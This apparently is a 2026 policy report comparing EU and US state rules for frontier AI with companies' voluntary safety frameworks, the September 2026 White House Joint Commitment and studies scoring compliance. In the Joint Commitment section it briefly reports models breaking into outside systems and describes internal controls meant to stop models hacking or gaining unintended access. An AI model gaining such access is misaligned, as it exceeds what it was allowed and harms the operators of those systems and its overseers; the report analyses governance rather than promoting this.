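California's law covers incident reporting and whistleblowers, and it addresses evidence at release and internal use through disclosure requirements. It lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable and provides no power to stop a model, so California has several of the same gaps as Britain.

UK developers still have to obey general law, such as the rules on data protection. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates it. After the Hugging Face incident, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business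 committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any specific action.

### The duties side by side

The table covers frontier models only. The EU column combines Article 55 with the Code of Practice, whose details bind only companies that chose to sign. The last column gives examples of voluntary practices, and few companies follow all of them.

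| | EU | California | New York and Illinois | What voluntary practice adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force | In force | New York from 1 January 2027; Illinois in stages to 2028 | Current, but the company can change it |
| **At release** | Full assessment, with a report to the AI Office | Public summary of the risk assessment | As California | Detailed test results and safety arguments |
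| **Periodic** | Model Report every 6 months for the most capable models; framework review every year | Internal-use summary every 3 months; framework review every year | As California, plus a yearly audit in Illinois | Public report on all models in scope every 3–6 months (Anthropic) |
| **Event-triggered** | New assessment when the old argument fails; incident reports in 2–15 days | New summary after a substantial modification; incident reports in 15 days | As California, with incident reports in 72 hours | Analysis of riskier internal models within 30 days (Anthropic) |
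| **Continuous** | Monitoring after release | No specific duty | No specific duty | Live monitoring of conversations and internal agents |
| **Thresholds** | Company must define tiers of acceptable risk | Company must describe its approach | As California, "in detail" in New York | Specific thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated research |
| **Conditions for pausing** | Company must not proceed if risk is unacceptable by its own tiers | None | None | Conditions for halting development, in eight of twelve frameworks |
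| **Outside checks** | External evaluators, with exceptions | Company must describe how it uses them | As California, plus the Illinois auditor | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |

US state law is strongest on disclosure and weakest on continuous assessment and stopping. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes company commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems. The US evidence supports this description, since voluntary frameworks cover much of what state law leaves out. The description fits Europe less well, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

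### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary text gains legal force most directly when a statute requires the company to comply with it. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run a new round of tests every three months, then skips one. No state law sets that interval, but SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the California attorney general could sue over the missed round and seek up to $1 million, depending on how serious the breach is. New York and Illinois use the same mechanism.

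If a promise appears only in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and not in the separate documents covering its statutory duties, the company can argue that breaking it does not breach the framework SB 53 requires. A court might disagree, because the law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy fits that description fairly well.

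All three states also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published a policy it had already stopped following would find it hard to rely on that exception. A company that meant to keep a promise but later changed its mind would probably be safe, at least if it promptly corrected the public text.

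Consumer law works in a similar way without mentioning AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and for decades it has treated breaking a privacy policy as one. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and settled the case with an order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC later alleged that it had violated the order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so large penalties tend to come only after an order.

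The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena demands evidence but does not establish that either company broke the law. A case based on a safety framework would be harder than one about privacy. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. Customers may well care whether a chatbot keeps their personal data private, but few choose one because its maker promised to pause training at a threshold.

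Investors can more plausibly claim that they relied on such statements. A company that sells shares to the public faces liability for misleading investors. This may help explain why Anthropic disclosed its decision on the automated research threshold in a securities filing before making any separate announcement.

### Whether this encourages companies to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one has a reason to prefer vague wording. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed its old three-month testing deadline by three days. If that deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, Anthropic would have been admitting a breach. A three-day delay would not have broken a promise to test "regularly".

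Vague wording is common. Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' frameworks on outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A regulator would probably find it very hard to prove that a company had broken any of these promises. But the state laws cannot have caused all of this caution, because OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53.

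Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing makes the decision look more suspicious, but it is weak evidence that the law influenced it. Anthropic had already loosened its testing schedule in 2024, before any such law existed, and it had other reasons to reconsider a burdensome promise that its competitors had not matched.

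However, legal pressure may have led some companies that had promised nothing to make commitments. The number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, as the EU's duties took effect and California passed its law, although many companies had also pledged at Seoul to publish them. Anthropic has also added demanding commitments since SB 53 took effect, including public Risk Reports on a fixed schedule, though it placed them in its voluntary policy.

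The fines are probably too small to change companies' behavior much. A large frontier developer makes more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, and a $3 million fine is less than 0.6%. The embarrassment of a lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine. A company that weakens its framework also risks criticism, because it has to publish the change and justify it.

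The incentive to promise less seems real but modest, and there is too little evidence to measure it. Testing it properly would require comparing versions of each framework from before and after September 2025, counting the promises that include a number, a date or a named person, and checking whether those promises moved into documents outside the statutory framework.

The incentive would grow if legislators raised the fines but still let companies decide what their frameworks contain. A minimum standard would counter it, because a company could not commit to less than the minimum. The EU's Code comes closest to such a standard, with its six-monthly updates and its rule against proceeding when risk is unacceptable. In the United States, the first opportunity to set one may come in New York, where the new office will be able to decide how much "detail" a framework needs.

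## Whether voluntary frameworks can anticipate regulation

Frontier developers wrote most of their safety frameworks before any law required them, and people often call this anticipating regulation. The phrase covers at least four aims, and a framework can achieve one without achieving the others.

### Four meanings of anticipation

A company may be **preparing for a known rule**, one that legislators have passed or are about to pass. It changes its practices early to spread the cost and correct mistakes before anyone can fine it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models left time for this. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers for another year, so a company that signed the Code of Practice at the start had that year to learn what the regulator expected.

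A company may also be shaping a future rule. Legislators who are new to a subject often start from an existing text, and whoever supplies that text has a good chance of getting a law they find acceptable. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the White House had issued an executive order on AI the day before, that two members of Congress had a bipartisan draft bill, and that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders the same week. Around the same time, AI executives offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards, with some of the oversight shared between governments and companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone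 can enforce them.

A company can **prevent a rule** by doing enough, visibly enough, that legislators or voters stop thinking a law is worth the trouble. Companies seldom admit to this aim, so the evidence for it is usually indirect.

Finally, a company may be **filling a gap** because no law is coming soon. It may act because it believes the risk is serious, or because its customers and staff expect it to. The White House commitments of 2023 were partly of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* notes that they were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which it warns could take a long time in the United States.

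One document can serve several of these aims, and people within a company may disagree about which matters most. A company's actions after the threat of regulation recedes are better evidence of its aim than the reasons it gave when it made its promises. If a bill fails, a company that made promises to prevent it has less reason to keep them, while a company that was filling a gap in the law has as much reason as before.

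### How much a threatened law is worth

The standard economic account of voluntary agreements comes from research on pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a deal. If the two cannot agree, the legislature may pass a law instead. In a simple version of the model, the company accepts voluntary measures as long as their cost is no more than

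*p* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance of the law and *L* is what the law would cost the company. This assumes that a deal removes the threat completely.

Suppose the law would cost the company 100. The company will spend up to 40 on voluntary measures if the law has a 40% chance of passing, but only up to 10 if the chance is 10%, even though the danger to the public may be the same.

The regulator also has a minimum it will accept, because it can refuse the deal and press for the law. Suppose the law would bring the public a benefit of 150, and voluntary measures are more efficient because the company can choose the cheapest ones, bringing a benefit of 2 for every 1 it spends. When *p* is 0.4, the regulator expects a benefit of 60 from pressing for the law (0.4 × 150), so it will want the company to spend at least 30.

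| | Chance of law 0.4 | Chance of law 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company will spend | 40 | 10 |
| Least the regulator will accept | 30 | 7.5 |
| Public benefit from a deal | 60 to 80 | 15 to 20 |
| Public benefit if the law passes | 150 | 150 |

With these numbers, a deal gives the public at least as much as it could expect from waiting to see whether the law passes, but much less than the law would. Where the deal falls within the range depends on who has more bargaining power. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could be good or bad for the environment, depending on bargaining power, the strength of the threat and the cost of raising public money for any subsidies.

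In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), citizens rather than a regulator decide whether to pursue a law, and they must spend time and money organising to win one. Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to them and a campaign would cost 30. They would campaign, because they would gain 20 overall. But if companies volunteer improvements worth slightly more than 20, the law would add less than 30 and a campaign would no longer be worthwhile. Everyone can be better off, because both sides avoid the expense of a political fight. The paper also found that companies in the US cut toxic chemical releases more where a larger membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely.

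Their argument also means that companies can offer less when citizens find it harder to organise. If the campaign cost 45, improvements worth just over 5 would be enough to prevent it.

A real pledge rarely removes the threat of a law altogether. If it reduces the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.3, it is worth only 10 to the company. But the company may recover some of the money it spent on the pledge if the law comes anyway and requires the same measures.

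Each company also has an incentive to let the others pay. Suppose a law would cost each of six companies 100, and together they could reduce its chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.1 by signing a pledge and spending 20 each to keep it. Each would save 30 in expected costs and come out 10 ahead. A company that signed but spent nothing would come out 30 ahead, as long as the other five still did enough to reduce the chance to 0.1. If all six reasoned like this, the pledge would achieve nothing. For it to work, the industry needs some way to punish members who break it.

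### What the model leaves out

The model includes only the cost of a possible new law, but AI companies have other reasons to spend money on safety, including their reputation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Business customers may also refuse to buy from a supplier that cannot show how it manages risk.

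AI developers can already be held liable under existing law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California law on computer access and fraud. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* welcomed the 2023 pledges partly because the promised testing would produce documents that the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence. But liability can also discourage voluntary safety work, because a cautious company lawyer might see those documents as a reason to test less.

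Conviction also influences what companies adopt voluntarily. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, when no American legislature was close to requiring one, and that policy included an implied promise to pause, which would be expensive to keep. The *p* × *L* formula would have predicted a much cheaper commitment. The policy is hard to explain unless some people at the company believed in it, though they may also have hoped that others would copy it.

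Even so, the formula fits some of what happened in the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner argue that the 2023 agreement "was anything but voluntary". They think the White House probably offered concessions to companies that signed, and they suspect it threatened those that might refuse. They offer no direct evidence of a threat, but if there was one, the agreement was very close to the deal that Segerson and Miceli describe.

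### Two industries that regulated themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to adopt codes of practice on pollution and plant safety.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They took government records of toxic releases from American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and estimated whether each plant released more or less than was normal for its size and industry. They then compared how members and non-members changed over time, because companies with worse records were more likely to join and a simple comparison of pollution levels would have understated any benefit from the programme.

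Members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. The study was observational, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. But a later study with a different method, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a similar result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

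King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. In the programme's first decade, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel anyone for breaking them. A company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing its practices.

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging case. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends a team of inspectors, including staff from other operators, to grade each plant about every two years.

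| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Who checked** | Each company assessed itself | Visiting teams of specialists and peers |
| **Who learned the result** | Mostly the company and the association | The operator's leaders, and the heads of other operators |
| **What followed a bad result** | Very little | Embarrassment in front of peers, higher insurance costs and, in extreme cases, a complaint to the board |
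| **What power the government had** | General environmental law | A specialist regulator that could close the plant |

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how these sanctions worked together at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board blaming senior management, and the top two executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

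Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. It is hard to tell how much of this big improvement was due to INPO, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the regulator was tightening its own rules during the same period. Researchers could study Responsible Care more rigorously partly because many companies stayed out.

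AI developers have one of the conditions that helped INPO. Another accident like Three Mile Island could have closed the whole nuclear industry, so each operator had a reason to care how the others behaved. A serious incident at one AI company also damages trust in the rest. But American electricity companies in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, and lost little by showing each other how they ran their reactors. AI companies compete directly and treat much of their research as secret. They also have no regulator that can close them for failing a safety inspection, and no shared insurer that charges more for a bad grade. For now they are closer to Responsible Care than to INPO, although the few that admit embedded evaluators have gone further than chemical companies did in the 1990s.

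### How company practice became law

Voluntary frameworks have been more successful at shaping rules. The California legislature states in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would formalise what it and several competitors already did.

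The link is less direct for the EU's Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it, and they could also draw on the AI Act, international standards and the Seoul pledges. But many of its measures closely resemble those companies had already published.

| Provision | Where it appears | Earlier voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | SB 53; the Code requires a framework and a published summary where necessary | Anthropic's policy of September 2023; the Seoul pledge of 2024 |
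| Capability thresholds or risk tiers | SB 53 and the Code | The first frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Public summary of risks at release | SB 53 | The companies' own reports on new models; the White House pledges of 2023 |
| Security for unreleased model weights | SB 53 and the Code | The White House pledges, in almost the same words as SB 53 |
| Lighter tests at set points, such as an amount of training compute | The Code | Compute triggers in the first frameworks |
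| Safety margin below a threshold | The Code | Anthropic's first policy |
| No release if the risk is unacceptable | The Code | The Seoul pledge |

Legislators added what a company cannot provide for itself, mainly fines, legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents to the government.

California copied the form of the voluntary frameworks but left out most of their demanding content, including specific thresholds and the promise to stop, which was the hardest for companies to keep. This made the law easier to pass and obey, but it lets companies weaken the content of their frameworks later.

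A practice can also enter the law just as companies lose confidence in it. Anthropic found that its safety margin did not work as intended, and all three pioneers have since dropped their compute triggers. The Code still uses a safety margin and lists training compute as one possible trigger. The compute trigger does little harm as an option, but the example is a reason for caution. Legislators copied these practices because they existed and companies could evidently manage them, and neither fact is evidence that the practices reduce risk.

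Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to Khan, OpenAI's blueprint proposes a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. If Congress agreed, ideas that OpenAI and other companies developed for themselves in 2023 would become national law by way of the states. This would make the rules more consistent, but its effect on safety would depend on whether Congress added minimum standards or, like the states, left the frameworks' content to the companies.

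### Preparing with general standards

Companies other than frontier developers more often prepare for regulation by adopting the NIST and ISO documents. In a few places this has a direct legal benefit. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that adopted NIST's guidance in 2024 had therefore partly prepared for the Texas law before it was passed.

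The same preparation is less useful in Europe. ISO 42001 focuses on how an organisation manages its own objectives and risks, while the AI Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies concluded that the ISO document did not cover everything the Act requires of a provider's quality management, and began writing a separate standard. A company with an ISO certificate has a head start on record-keeping and assigning responsibilities, but still has a good deal of work to do to comply.

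### When the expected rule does not arrive

Companies that prepare early for regulation risk misjudging what the government will do, and this has happened several times. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems six days before they were due to apply. A recruitment software company that had hired staff and advisers to meet the August 2026 deadline had then prepared 16 months earlier than it needed to, while a competitor that had done nothing faced no penalty.

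Other rules disappeared. In October 2023, the Biden administration followed its voluntary commitments with an executive order that required companies to disclose training runs above 10^26 computing operations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the reporting rule as revoked. A company that had built a reporting process for the rule no longer needed it for that purpose 15 months after the order. It may have been able to reuse some of the work, because California later chose the same threshold for SB 53.

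State laws could change too. Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) reports that in March the administration published a four-page outline that it wanted to turn into a federal law superseding several state AI laws. Congress was still at an impasse in late September, according to Duball, so companies have to comply with rules that may not last.

The government sometimes intervenes in ways that nobody could have prepared for. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which were not written for AI safety, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not have learned from any safety framework what would satisfy the department. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls this power a "kill switch" and argues that an administration that had it would ignore any new framework that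 Congress passed.

How much a company loses by preparing for a law that changes or never passes depends on what it prepared. Incident logs, test results and staff who can run an evaluation are useful under almost any rule, and they reduce risk even if no rule comes. Forms and procedures designed for one regulator are of little use once that regulator changes its requirements. A company unsure what the law will be should probably start with work it would want to do anyway and leave the paperwork until the text is final.

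### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short voluntary agreement at the White House. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general and does not refer to machines that surpass people at everything.

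The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
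- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The structure resembles the way banks organise their controls, and the last layer addresses a real weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The warnings would have been harder to brush aside if safety staff had been reporting directly to a board committee. But a committee that meets every few months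 would still have been too slow to stop the break-ins.

Promising an outside auditor goes beyond current American law, since the audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028. The agreement is also a bigger change for some signatories than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outsiders working on their premises or had promised to admit them, while NVIDIA and xAI had frameworks that did not address when or how often to evaluate a model.

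The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that Trump's list of agencies that could deal with bad actors left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most experience of punishing companies for broken promises. Neither Duball nor Mascellino reports a deadline, an interval between audits or a duty to publish the results. According to The Straits Times, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it. A board that could inspect and compare companies would make the arrangement more like INPO, particularly if a poor grade had consequences.

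Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which the president opposes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". A federal law must therefore have looked unlikely to the companies, and the economic model predicts that they would then agree only to commitments that required little of them. The pledge has no dates or penalties, which fits that prediction, but it would also fit if the companies were sincere and wrote the document in a hurry after a summer of incidents.

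Supporters of the agreement differ on how much it settles. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought he treated the matter as settled. Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

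Critics object mainly that the companies control their own oversight. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that they remain free to define its scope and scale. An auditor can assess only what the company asks it to examine, so a company could fully keep this promise by commissioning a narrow audit every few years. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further and told NPR that the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

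Wheeler's objection seems right about the text, but it does not show that the pledge is worthless. If the six companies appoint serious auditors and publish the findings, Congress will have a working model to copy, as California did with the first frameworks. But legislators who would rather not act will be able to cite the agreement as a reason to wait even if the auditors simply defer to the companies.

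## How far companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is too recent to judge, but companies have made similar promises since 2023. Researchers and campaigners have checked whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised, whether those frameworks are any good, and whether the companies follow them. These are separate questions, because a company can easily follow a vague framework that requires very little, and another can break a precise limit soon after publishing it. There is plenty of evidence on whether frameworks exist and how good they are, but much less on whether companies follow them.

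### How researchers turn a promise into a score

Most promises are too vague to mark simply as kept or broken. Researchers therefore divide each promise into smaller criteria, score each one against public evidence and combine the scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the eight White House promises of 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They drew up 30 yes-or-no criteria from the text and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero when they could not find enough evidence.

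Assessing these commitments takes a lot of judgement. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, but the White House text does not define such a team or explain what empowering it would involve. Wang and colleagues required a company to name the team and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources, authority over risks, or both. Google passed, partly because it had built trust and safety assessments into its preparations for launching a model. OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee, but the company failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft also failed, despite having a council on responsible AI.

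Another scorer might reasonably have accepted OpenAI's board committee. Accepting it would have raised OpenAI's score on the promise about risks to society from 75% to 100%, and its overall score from 83% to 87%.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no decisions (76%). They call this substantial agreement, but if both had said yes at random 53% of the time, the share of yeses in the final scores, they would still have agreed on about half the decisions. Their actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and published a reason for every final score, so readers can check the scores. Even so, a gap of one criterion, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, means very little.

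### The White House promises

On average, the companies met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind the score |
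|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | Companies whose models make no audio or images passed automatically; the eight others averaged 84% |
| Report on what systems can and cannot do | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities, but only five published tests for severe risks |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Twelve did safety research, but only two had an empowered trust and safety team |
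| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 joined a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a government non-public information |
| Test before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk in the text |
| Help with major social problems | 35% | No company met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI |
| Help outsiders report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
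| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weights come from different parts of the same paper and differ because of one company, Palantir. The detailed results give Palantir, a software company, full marks because it does not seem to develop frontier models, but the summary lists it among the companies that scored zero.

Automatic passes inflate other scores as well. Palantir received seven of its 14 points for criteria that did not apply to it. Without those criteria, its overall score would fall from 47% to 30%. Anthropic's would fall only from 80% to 77%.

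The companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or good for business. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, and joining a forum takes little effort. The low score for protecting weights is harder to interpret, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences in public. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence that they had kept their promises. Meta, for example, had said it intended to set up a programme to detect insider threats, and received a zero because it gave no evidence of having done so.

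Outsiders will not respond to a bounty they have not heard of, so secrecy cannot explain the poor result on reporting flaws. The scoring method explains part of it. The White House text let companies either create a new bounty, contest or prize, or add AI to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues treated these options as two separate criteria, so a company that did only one scored 50%. If one is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise in full and the other eight did not keep it at all. That result is better than the 34% score, but still poor for one of the easier promises to keep.

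According to Wang and colleagues, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* had earlier found much the same pattern. Six of the first seven signatories answered questions about their progress in 2024. They had done more on testing, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws.

### Whether the promised frameworks exist

The central promise made at Seoul in 2024 is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reviewed the sixteen original signatories after their deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

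These grades seem to reflect both whether a company has a framework and how good it is. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company on the list of ten may have published something incomplete. xAI had released a draft that month and followed it with a fuller version in August.

By December 2025, METR had counted frameworks from twelve companies. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, joined the pledge later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had made the pledge but published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, still lists Mistral and Zhipu,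 now called Z.ai, as having none. Failing to publish a framework is the clearest kind of breach on record, because it does not depend on how anyone interprets the pledge's wording.

### Whether the frameworks are any good

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a seven-point scale from 0% to 100% and gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for having a senior officer in charge of risk. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its framework doesn't make clear whether this person makes the decisions or challenges them. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on this criterion.

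In the version of the study revised in 2026, Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies did fairly well at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Elsewhere they did badly:

- Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and none scored above 10%.
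- No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify.
- The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and some of the methods it calls for may not exist yet, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it keeps a third of its promises. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, which is a fairer benchmark. That is three times the median score, so most companies could improve a lot by copying each other's provisions.

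Because the study scores only the text of each framework, a high score depends partly on drafting. A company can raise its score by changing "may" to "will" without changing what it does. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, and the good result need not be due to favouritism, since people who know the criteria can easily write a document that meets them.

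The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, harms that have already occurred, and whistleblower protection. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

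Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, between a C (2.0) and a C+ (2.3), and the index lists it as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades cover more than whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A company that had kept all its promises could still lose marks for not endorsing the call. The experts also marked companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause, which is different from breaking a promise still in force.

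Part of the index compares companies' promises with their conduct. Reviewers judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for instance, but Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

### Where the scores agree

The table gives results for companies that appear in at least two of the three scored studies. A dash means the study did not cover the company.

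| Company | White House criteria met (Wang and colleagues) | Quality of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade for framework (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
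| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D | F |

The three studies largely agree on how the companies rank. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three, and NVIDIA and Cohere come last among the eight companies covered by both of the studies that give percentage scores. The scores differ between studies because each uses a different standard. OpenAI did most of what a modest pledge required, but its framework falls far short of what Stelling and colleagues would expect in a high-risk industry.

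Whether Google or Meta ranks higher depends on what a study scores. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes threats more concretely and Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion, but a one-point lead is too small to mean much. Google does better in the other two studies, which also give credit for what companies do outside their frameworks.

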